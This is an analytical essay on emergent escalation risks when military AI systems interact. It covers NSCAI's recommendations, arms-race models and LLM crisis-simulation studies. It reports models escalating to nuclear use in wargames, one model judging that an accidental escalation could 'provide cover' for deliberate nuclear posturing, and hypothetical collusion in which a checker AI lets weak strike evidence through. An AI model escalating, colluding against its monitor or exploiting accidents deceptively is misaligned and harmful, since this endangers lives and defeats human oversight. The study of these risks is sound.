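# Anticipating emergent behavior when military AI systems interact

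## What the US commission warned of and what it asked for

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to track objects, rank targets, steer drones and advise commanders. Each system usually has its own developer and passes its own tests. In use, however, one system may take another's output as its input, or two may react to each other's moves, and the pair may then behave in a way that neither did in testing. Engineers call this emergent behavior. Between opposing forces, it can take the form of unintended escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that no responsible person chose. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body to the US government, described this kind of failure in 2020 and 2021 and asked for testing, monitoring and research to deal with it.

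Congress established the commission in 2018 (NSCAI, 2020). The law that created it required it to examine AI from many sides, including the potential risks of military use, according to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, who were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. They could recommend and draft legislation but could not bind any agency.

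The relevant text is the Key Considerations, a set of recommended practices for building and using AI responsibly. It first appeared on July 22, 2020, in a quarterly submission to Congress and the executive branch that ran to 198 pages (DLA Piper, 2020). The commission also issued an abridged version, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The final report followed on March 1, 2021, and NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* includes an abridged text. A month later Eric Horvitz, the commissioner who chaired the work on ethics, and three co-authors published a fuller version, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young et al., 2021), which presents the practices as a minimum. The commission wanted the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and several other departments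 to adopt them for the systems they buy as well as those they build.

### Where the warning stands

The warning appears in the overview of the section on engineering practices, one of five sections in the Key Considerations, before any recommendation. Horvitz and colleagues divide the failures of machine-learning systems into intentional and unintentional ones. Attackers cause intentional failures, for instance by contaminating a model's training data. Unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system meets its goal as literally specified but defeats the purpose, and distributional shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in testing.

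The commission also warned of damaging behavior that arises when several AI systems interact after their makers developed and tested each one in isolation. Composition, the joining of AI systems so that the output of one affects the behavior of another, can be planned or accidental, and can happen inside one service, between agencies, or between US systems and those of allies, adversaries and potential adversaries. The commission expected composition to produce "unexpected and poorly characterized behaviors". The abridged text of July 2020 includes the same warning in one sentence. The warning is based on engineering reasoning, with footnotes to general work on how machine-learning systems fail, and neither version supports it with a military case.

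The recommended practices come a page later, but the one on risk assessment does not mention interactions with other AI systems. Under it, agencies should consider privacy and civil liberties, the law of armed conflict, human rights, system security, and the chance that someone leaks, steals or weaponizes the technology before they develop or acquire a system. The closest recommendation is a separate item on documentation, under which developers should record the connections between systems and the complications these may bring. A program manager could follow the risk-assessment item fully and still clear a new system without asking what other systems it would interact with.

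The engineering passage also does not mention escalation. Horvitz and colleagues mention it in the section on system performance, where they suggest that the United States might discuss common testing standards with strategic competitors to make inadvertent escalation less likely. The commission's main statement on the subject is in chapter 4 of the final report.

### Escalation in the final report

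In that chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI commissioners judged that well-made autonomous weapons would bring military and even humanitarian benefits, but that their unchecked global use risks unintended escalation and unstable crises. This could happen because weapons fail to perform as intended, because machines or people misread signals, or because weapons meet on the battlefield in untried combinations, which the commissioners called "challenging and untested complexities of interaction". They added that AI will probably speed up warfare and leave less time to de-escalate. NSCAI's official web summary keeps the general warning about escalation but omits the sentence on interactions.

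Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, traces the passage on escalation to a November 2020 meeting between commission representatives and arms control experts. The experts feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, fighting could move too fast for humans to understand, a scenario often known as a "flash war". They asked for automated "tripwires" that would block an escalatory step until a human approved it. Klare was writing for the Arms Control Association, which organized the meeting, so he had some reason to see the meeting's influence, but the final report does include the tripwires.

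The commissioners were less worried about American weapons. They judged that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that US systems are safe and reliable, and they found little evidence that competitors have equally rigorous ones. That judgment is in tension with chapter 7 of the same report. The chapter, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, says that AI systems must perform as intended when they interact with people and with other systems, that traditional testing cannot assure this, and that the government needs a new type of testing. The two chapters are easiest to reconcile if the confident judgment is read as one about single weapons and the approvals they go through.

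Much of chapter 4 is about getting other countries to test their weapons properly. That would help against weapons that malfunction, but it would do less about interaction, because two weapons can each pass a rigorous test and still set each other off. Two of the chapter's proposals do address interaction. One is the tripwires. The other is an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near each other, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists among the measures the United States and the Soviet Union took to try to avoid miscalculation. Since the commission ended, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has argued that AI systems could set off rapid escalation by responding to each other, even under human oversight.

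### How a better part can make a worse whole

Horvitz and colleagues define emergence as the principle that a whole has properties that are meaningful only when attributed to the whole. These properties depend on what the parts do and how they connect, and an outside stimulus may trigger them, so nobody can find emergent behavior by examining each part alone. Horvitz and colleagues discuss emergence in systems of systems, in which different organizations develop and manage separate systems that work together on a task none of them could do alone. Defense engineers have dealt with these for years. Horvitz and colleagues thought AI makes them harder to manage, because AI components are harder to keep as separate modules than ordinary software is.

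The paper's example is a targeting pipeline of three systems. A tracker and classifier follows and labels objects, a target prioritizer ranks them by importance, and a third tool uses the ranking to pair weapons with targets. People may supervise at any stage, and the paper counts them as agents too, meaning participants that choose actions and respond to one another.

In a chain like this, improving one system can make the result worse. Horvitz and colleagues state the problem without working through an example, but invented figures can show how it happens. Suppose the classifier mislabels ten civilian fuel trucks as missile launchers in a typical hour. The prioritizer's engineers have tuned it to discount apparent launchers that move like fuel trucks, so it catches nine of the ten, and one false target reaches the pairing tool. The classifier's developer then releases a better model that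 makes only five mistakes an hour, all of them buses. The prioritizer has no rule for buses, so all five reach the pairing tool. Halving the classifier's errors has increased the false targets reaching the pairing tool from one to five an hour.

Every component test would look fine, because the new classifier beats the old one on its own benchmark and the prioritizer, which nobody changed, still passes the test it passed last year. The failure came from an assumption about the kind of mistake the classifier would pass to the prioritizer. That assumption no longer held, and probably nobody had written it down. Horvitz and colleagues name unchallenged assumptions of this sort as a frequent cause of failure in composed systems.

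Some compositions of systems form a loop rather than a one-way pipeline. In 2014, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described "hidden feedback loops", in which a system learns from behavior in the outside world while its own output shapes that behavior. The targeting pipeline would contain such a loop if commanders sent more sensors wherever the prioritizer ranked targets highly. More sensors would find more objects there, and the ranking would rise again. Two opposing forces whose systems react to each other also form a loop, but each side controls only half of it.

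The evidence for these warnings comes from the commercial sector. Besides Sculley's work, Horvitz and colleagues cite Megha Srivastava and colleagues on updates that degrade the systems around them, and a Microsoft case study of software teams. In the abridged text, NSCAI wrote that unexpected interactions commonly occur in military-style "integrated simulations and exercises", but the reference it gave for such failures was again to Sculley. These sources are good support for the mechanism, but they don't show how often it operates among weapons.

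### Tests, monitoring and research

The recommendations that address the warning are in the section on system performance. The most direct is that agencies should test how machines interact when they will work together as a system of systems. Testers should focus on the interfaces, where one system passes something to the next, and stress them with extreme inputs and with situations that break the designers' assumptions. Horvitz and colleagues were concerned about both accidents caused by combining systems and deliberate attacks. In the targeting example, a stress test would feed the prioritizer mislabeled buses or other mislabeled objects before a real classifier did.

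This works for combinations that somebody foresaw. For the rest, the commission recommends monitoring. It gives the example of operators connecting a US system to an ally's because the opportunity arises, and concedes that developers cannot deal adequately with such uses in advance. Some of the confidence in the combination then has to come from watching it run. The commission points to existing techniques for this: runtime assurance, which checks a system against set limits while it operates, and methods for managing interference between software features. Elsewhere it recommends designs that can switch to a reliable, reduced mode when something goes wrong.

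This position is candid, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to choose a monitor's limits before knowing what the unplanned combination will do. Monitoring also works only if there is time to intervene. An operator who sees a logistics program go wrong can usually stop it and repair the damage, which is not true of a weapon that has already fired.

The remaining requests are for research, which implies that the methods did not yet exist. Horvitz and colleagues wanted work on complex-system testing, so that people could understand, predict and control systems of systems. In the abridged text of 2020, the commission had asked for better ways to predict and control the behavior of individual AI systems, so that combining them would not have bad results. The fuller text focuses on the behavior of the whole, which fits the warning better because knowledge of the individual systems is not enough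 to predict emergent behavior.

The commission also asked for research on situations with many agents, including groups that mix humans and AI, and for the use of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The abridged 2020 version does not mention game theory. An example in Chapter 4 shows why the details of the game matter. The commission proposed that nuclear powers each promise to leave launch decisions to humans, and described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can verify is worth little. But the commissioners reasoned that a country has less incentive to build a risky system if it trusts that others are not building one. That is a different game, usually called an assurance game, in which restraint by both sides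 can hold as long as each believes the other will show it. Whether the promise would improve stability therefore depends on which game the countries are in.

### Own systems, allied systems, adversary systems

The commission's engineering warning groups US, allied and adversary systems in one sentence, but they pose very different problems for anyone trying to foresee emergent behavior. The US has more chance to test its own systems together than to test them with allied systems, and it has the least chance to test them with adversary systems.

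A force can test its own systems together because it owns the hardware, can read the code and can order the developers to work together. But no one will test every combination, because there are too many. Twenty systems make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an update to any one system means retesting 19 pairs. Testers therefore have to guess which combinations matter, although in principle they could test any of them.

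Joint tests with allied systems depend on partners agreeing to share interfaces, data and some knowledge of how their systems fail, which they may hold back for commercial or security reasons. Horvitz and colleagues treated combining systems with those of allies as a matter for coordination and wanted common measures of performance. In chapter 4, the commission likewise asked for shared standards for development and testing. If partners agree, the problem becomes much like anticipating how a force's own systems will interact. But when operators link systems in the middle of an operation, they have to rely on monitoring alone.

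A force cannot test its AI systems jointly with an adversary's because states keep their weapons' code secret. NSCAI cited this secrecy as one reason for rejecting a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It argued that inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and that states were unlikely to permit this because it would endanger the systems' security. A force can build a stand-in for the adversary's software from intelligence reports and guesswork, but testing against it only shows how the force's own system behaves with the stand-in. The adversary may also change its software the week before a crisis, or deliberately provoke the other side's system once it has learned how that system reacts.

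## What theory can predict about interacting systems

Two systems that are each stable alone can be unstable together, so testers who examined each system separately might miss the danger even if they could read both sides' code. The classic demonstration is Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races between governments. Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing the causes of war as equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War (Smith, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, 2020).

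### Richardson's arms-race equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of two rival countries. Richardson described how fast each changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent grievances that exist regardless of the level of arms.

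Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first country's arms then rise by k/a, the point at which the extra burden cancels the extra fear. Likewise, one more unit in the first country raises the second's arms by l/b. A disturbance that travels from one country to the other and back is therefore multiplied by kl/ab. If ab is larger than kl, the disturbance shrinks on every round trip and the rivals settle at a fixed level, but if ab is smaller, it grows. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) describe the condition for stability as the product of the two sides' economic self-restraint being greater than the product of their mutual fear.

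Neither country can check this condition by studying only itself, because half of the numbers describe the other country. Testing one system alone resembles the case where the second country does not react at all. In that case, l is zero and the condition holds however strongly the first country reacts.

The model has a weak record as an account of real arms races. Richardson compared it with the military spending of the two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, as Smith points out, and most surveys have found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both went nuclear. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), Richardson himself called the treatment a caricature,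 and elsewhere he wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That qualification matters less when the parties are machines, because software with a fixed rule for responding to the other side applies it without deliberating.

### Two gains and a loop

The ratios k/a and l/b are response gains. They measure how strongly one side responds to a change in the other's behavior, and a gain of 1 means it matches the change. In a hypothetical case, two states patrol a sea border with drones controlled by software systems A and B. A puts up eight drones for every ten extra that B has in the air, a gain p of 0.8. B puts up eleven for every ten of A's, a gain q of 1.1. A mistakes a fishing fleet for a landing force and launches ten extra drones, and B responds with eleven. After the fishing boats leave, A still keeps about nine extra drones up because of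 B's eleven. Each round trip multiplies the surplus by pq, or 0.88, so 28% of it is left after ten round trips.

Then A's developer issues an update that raises p to 1.0. The factor becomes 1.1, so the same mistake grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten round trips and 117 times after fifty. Ten drones would become almost 1,200. Neither side has that many, and one side would run out of drones or open fire long before then, so the arithmetic is better for showing whether a disturbance starts to grow than where it ends.

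Both versions of A look stable when tested against an opponent that does not react. If the tester flies ten extra drones, the earlier version responds with eight and the updated version with ten, and the escalation stops there. A reviewer might even prefer the updated version, since an exact match seems proportionate.

A stable pair can also cause trouble by amplifying a lasting disturbance. If the fishing fleet stays all season, A keeps responding to the fleet as well as to B. With the original gains, A settles at about 83 extra drones instead of ten. The closer the product of the gains is to 1, the larger the amplification.

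None of these figures depends on how long each round trip takes. At one a day, fifty round trips take about seven weeks, which gives officials on both sides time to notice and telephone each other, but at one a second they take less than a minute.

Slowing systems down can make them less safe. Faria and Martynyuk added a time lag to Richardson's equations and proved that a pair that meets his condition can still become unstable if the lag is too long. Each side keeps acting on old figures, overshoots, corrects too late and overshoots the other way. With the original gains of 0.8 and 1.1, and with a and b both set at 1 per day, the limit by their formula is about 19 hours. They found that the limit is only a third of what an earlier analysis had given. But in their model each side reacts late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If only the news about the rival came late, a pair that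 met Richardson's condition would stay stable at any lag. In practice, the worry is therefore an approval process that delays withdrawals for as long as it delays deployments.

### The "flash war" argument

People who warn of a flash war worry about short round trips. The best known of them is Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an article for Foreign Policy that CNAS (2018) also posted, he noted that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no such fail-safe. In a 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued at more length that speed wins fights, so each side has a reason to hand decisions to machines even if the machines make worse ones. Once both sides have done so, he argued, people can't follow or control the exchange. He compares this to the 2010 Flash Crash,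 in which trading programs that reacted to one another helped to drive US share prices down within minutes.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* gives another reason military systems might have high gains. Their designers will probably build them to win, and escalation can be the best way to win the present engagement even when it leaves both sides worse off.

A flash war requires gains that multiply to more than 1, short round trips, and systems with authority to act without a human. If any one of these is missing, the argument fails or becomes much weaker. Physical distance often makes the round trips long. A small drone flying at 20 meters a second needs 50 seconds to cover a kilometer, and a long-range missile leaves some minutes of warning. Cyber operations, jamming and close-range air defense leave far less time. Scharre himself expects machine-speed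 warfare along a whole front to be several decades away, although warships have had automatic modes for missile defense since at least the 1980s.

The usual proposals for breaking the loop are pauses, limits on authority and human decisions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests enforced pauses when systems pass set thresholds, or an automatic return to earlier strategies. In the border example, either side could do this alone. If A stops responding to B, A's gain falls to zero and the loop ends, whatever B's software does. But A would also stop responding to a real attack. On a stock exchange, one authority can halt everyone at once, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that combat has no equivalent. The center proposes a treaty requiring circuit breakers in all military AI, tied to a measure of escalation, but admits that an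 aggressor might learn to stay just below the trigger.

Human approval helps only if the reviewer changes the response. Suppose a commander reviews each of A's responses after the update and trims it by 5%. The factor falls from 1.1 to 1.045, and the surplus still grows ninefold in fifty round trips. Trimming by 10% lowers the factor to 0.99, just enough to make the surplus shrink. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that supervision under time pressure becomes rubber-stamping because people trust the machine and have too little time to disagree. If so, requiring human approval mostly delays the responses without changing them.

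The reply is much stronger for nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the feared scenarios require a leader who consults an AI about a strike or has already handed the decision to a machine, and either is politically very unlikely. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions, and points to the nonbinding agreement of November 2024 in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said humans must keep control. But Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, is more worried about AI in the sensors, intelligence systems and conventional weapons around the nuclear forces. Errors there could pass from system to system and reach leaders who don't know that AI shaped what they are reading.

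A flash war is plausible in the form of a fast local clash between automated systems at short range or in cyberspace. Escalation to a large war would still depend on people, who would have to decide quickly with fighting already under way.

### Why testing every combination fails

Testing every combination of systems would take too long to be a practical alternative to theory. Twenty systems make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples if each system has only one version. If five versions of each are in service, every pair has 25 version pairings, or 4,750 in all, and the number of triples rises to 142,500. At ten tests a day, the pairings would take almost 16 months and the triples 39 years, and by then the developers would have replaced all the versions.

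Testing systems in pairs is not enough either. Smith notes that in Richardson's model, every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. Suppose three identical systems each respond to a rival's increase with 0.6 times that increase. Any two of them are stable, because the product of their gains is 0.36, which is below 1. When all three interact, each responds to two rivals. If both rivals go up by ten, it goes up by twelve, and the increases keep growing as the others respond in the same way.

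Theory could spare testers from running 4,750 pairings. They could instead measure the gain of each of the 100 versions against a scripted opponent, then multiply the gains for each pair. This would have caught the update in the border example. But the method works only if one number can describe how a system responds, and often it can't. A system may ignore ten drones and fire at eleven, or treat one kind of opponent differently from another. The outcome then depends partly on which systems meet, and testers can't find this interaction effect by measuring each system alone.

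### Sorting the ways interaction can fail

Escalation is only one possible failure. Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and by what their owners want them to do.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A military equivalent would be two allied drone swarms that follow different rules for avoiding collisions, and so both climb into the same airspace.

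Conflict, in this usage, covers any case where agents with different goals end up with one result when another available result would have been better for one side and no worse for the other. The military example is AI in command and control that sets off rapid, unintended escalation.

Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that their owners do not want. Hammond and colleagues take their main cases from markets, but it could also happen in military systems. For example, a targeting system and the AI that checks its work could both learn that approved strikes earn a good score, leading the checker to let weak evidence through. That would undermine runtime monitoring wherever one AI monitors another.

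The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. In the table below, the Soviet case comes from the paper, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | What happens | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | A system cannot tell whether the other side's radar is on for a drill or an attack |
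| Network effects | A small local change spreads through the connections | One sensor's false track reaches every system that shares its picture |
| Selection pressures | Training or purchasing rewards harmful habits | An agent that learned by winning war games strikes first |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other form a feedback loop | Two patrol systems have gains that multiply to more than 1 |
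| Commitment and trust | A promise or threat is believable only if it is hard to undo | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was out of action |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires a goal or ability that no member has | Separate search, ranking and routing tools together pursue a target nobody assigned |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents | An enemy deceives a weak allied system in order to mislead a stronger one |

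The list is useful mainly because different risk factors need different remedies. A shared rule would fix the problem between the two swarms, but it would do nothing about opponents who gain from hiding their intentions. The list is of limited use for prediction. Hammond and colleagues say that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete, and they offer case studies for every factor except emergent agency.

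### Looking for unsafe interactions

Engineers can use hazard analysis to get from a general list to a particular system. With older methods, they start from a broken part and trace the consequences. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they start from the losses that people want to avoid and look for unsafe control, including cases where every part works as designed.

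In a simplified application of the method to the border patrols, analysts would first name the loss, an unintended battle, and the hazard that could lead to it, such as armed drones massing within range of each other without a human decision. They would then diagram who controls what and what information comes back. Here, the commander sets rules for the software, the software directs the drones, and sensors report on B. Next, the analysts would ask how giving or withholding each command could be unsafe. For example, the software could fail to order more launches during a real incursion, order them when B is only reacting to A, order them before the effect of the last launch is visible, or keep the order in force after B has withdrawn.

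In the last step of STPA, analysts look for causes. A launches more drones in response to B's reaction because A's software can count the drones B has up but cannot determine that A's own launch prompted them. Component tests would not find this problem, because no component is faulty. The remedy might be a cap on automatic launches, or a rule that a human must approve any increase soon after one of A's own. STPA gives no probabilities and would not reveal that the factor is 1.1, but it would show testers which gain to measure. It also depends on analysts thinking of B as something that reacts.

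Security researchers have begun related work on groups of AI agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers map threats before deployment, including kinds that nobody has yet seen in practice, and then simulate attacks in a closed environment. This approach starts mainly from attackers, while STPA covers accidents as well. The paper also notes that agents can coordinate in ways that look innocent even to an observer who reads every message, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on monitoring.

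### The other side's numbers

A force knows its own gain but has to estimate its adversary's. Suppose A's gain is again 0.8, and its intelligence service estimates that B's is between 1.0 and 1.4. The factor is then between 0.80 and 1.12, so the theory cannot predict whether the next mistake will die out or grow. B's gain may also change. If the systems keep learning from each other, their behavior can become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. Hammond and colleagues know of no such case among today's leading AI systems, but theoretical work suggests that chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows.

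States could narrow their estimates of each other's gains by sharing more information. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that an incidents agreement like the one NSCAI proposed could give them a forum for this. Without an agreement, A can still protect itself by lowering its own gain. If B's gain might be as high as 1.4, A can keep the pair stable by holding its own below 0.71, provided the estimate is right. However, A would then respond more weakly if B's drones really were starting an attack.

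## What experiments with interacting AI agents show

An AI agent's disposition is how it tends to act when tested alone. Researchers can separate disposition from interaction effects only if they test the same agent both alone and with others, and few have done so. Most of the work since 2024 uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers can give one the role of a head of state with a few paragraphs of text and replay a crisis many times.

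Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In this study, language models played eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and in some runs the escalation score rose by more than 50% in a single turn. But the same model played all eight nations in each simulation, so a model inclined to arm itself whatever the others did could have produced much the same curves as one that armed only in response to its neighbors' build-ups.

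### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, issued a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over.

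The models chose from 30 actions, seeing only a verbal description of each. Each action also had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A return to the starting positions scored 0 and a tactical nuclear strike 450. The side that acted more forcefully in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

Deadlines made the biggest difference. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175 in games without a deadline, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline it was 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

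That jump is a disposition that testing GPT-5.2 alone could have revealed, provided the test had a deadline. Such a test would not have revealed the interaction effect, which is that GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled its opponents. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort on the turn when GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes.

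Payne also compared pairings within one scenario, a test of alliance leadership. Claude and Gemini reached 850, Claude and GPT-5.2 reached 575, and GPT-5.2 playing itself never went above 125 in 40 turns. Much of this pattern could simply reflect Claude's greater tendency to escalate than GPT-5.2's, rather than an interaction effect. GPT-5.2's own peak in this scenario was at most 250, so the 575 was Claude's. Each pairing also played only one game, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

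Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but measuring the effect of the threats themselves would also require the rate of de-escalation after milder actions. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions taken.

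### Accidents that only one side knew about

The simulation could also override a model's choice. Whenever a model acted at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising the action by one to three steps. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the affected side learned that this was an accident, so the opponent had to guess at the intention behind the harsher action.

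Accidents happened in 86% of games. Like the fishing fleet in the border example, they are disturbances that neither side chose and that can travel around the loop. The models could have admitted to accidents in their public statements, but some tried to exploit them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. To measure whether these disturbances grew, researchers would have to replay the same games with and without the accident.

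Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from this mechanism. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000. Payne describes these wars as GPT-5.2's choices in some footnotes but corrects this in the main text and a later footnote. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war, and it did so once.

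A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the totals for each model include these accidents. The objection is sound if the totals are meant to describe the models' dispositions, since GPT-5.2's rate of all-out war falls from 14% to zero without the accidents. It matters less for the finding about deadlines. Based on the ranges Payne reports, removing the two accidents lowers GPT-5.2's median peak under a deadline from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

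### Similar questions without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured only models' dispositions, using multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no later turns. It posed 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, to eight models. The researchers varied the country and wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Every model chose nuclear use itself in less than 2% of answers.

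Payne, by contrast, saw tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games, and in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) called the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The summary from his university, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, instead gives 95% as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats. Part of the gap arises because each game contains many choices. An average game had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 92% of games would contain at least one, even if neither model reacted to the other. But a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to nuclear use in only 47% of games, about half the share Payne saw. The rest could come from interaction, from the scenarios or from the rule that rewarded force.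 Running the same crises against a scripted opponent would help to separate these explanations.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single run cannot characterize a model. Forecasting how two models will interact is harder still. If each independently gives its usual answer 80% of the time, both will do so in 64% of turns, but on every turn in only 11% of five-turn sequences, and every departure changes the other model's next input. The rate of nuclear options also varied by country, averaging 31% across models when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

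### Comparisons with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played the same four crises in class. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in about 25% to 54% of decisions. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%, which the researchers interpret as models updating their strategies differently from people.

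The drop may reflect the lack of interaction more than any difference in judgment. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they played the second. The published prompt has one model decide for every country, in both rounds, within a single answer, so the model had no other system to react to and no results to learn from.

### More powers, a known end and messages

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces conflict to a choice between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace and then mutual attack. The worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Four models each played against copies of themselves under four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

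| Condition | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 34 of 80 (43%) | 33 |

The experimental conditions concern relations between agents, but most wars began in the first period, before any agent had seen another's move. The results therefore mainly show what first move a model makes when given a particular description of the game.

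In Chupilkin's experiment, the prospect of being able to talk reduced war. Chupilkin credits communication with letting agents build trust, but agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and almost all the difference between games with and without messaging had appeared by then. After a peaceful first period, just one game broke down in either condition, so messages had almost nothing left to prevent.

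Some of the effect of adding a third power also comes from having one more agent that might attack. If each copy had attacked as often as it did in the two-agent games, independently of the others, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate was about ten points higher than that, which suggests that models attack more readily when they face two rivals. Anthropic's Sonnet, for instance, started no wars in 20 two-agent games, but six of its 20 three-agent games ended in war.

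When the models knew which period would be the last, they often reasoned backward from it. They reasoned that nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, so nobody can expect restraint in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Together, this reasoning and GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines are a strong reason to include time limits in any test of a military AI adviser.

### Simple measures to reduce escalation

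In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation in the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, for all eight nations. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature.

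The results do show that an agent's disposition can change with little intervention. But all eight nations received the same treatment, so the results don't show what happens when only one side is restrained. In theory, one side can stop a feedback loop by responding less strongly to the other, but this weakens its defense. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even while losing ground and lost every time to another model, which suggests how serious that weakness can be.

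### Objections to simulated crises

Critics can fairly object that the scenarios push models toward force. In one text, Payne told both sides that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, Payne wrote that when a nation faces annihilation, all options must be considered. Payne replies that models with the same briefings behaved very differently, so the briefings did not dictate the outcome. This supports the finding that the models differ, but more balanced texts might still have lowered the overall level of violence.

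Some scenarios, including the one about a first strike, always had a deadline and the others never did, so differences between the scenarios could also explain the change in the models' behavior. Payne acknowledges this, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likely cause. It probably was for GPT-5.2, given how large the change was, but it would be easy to test this by running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

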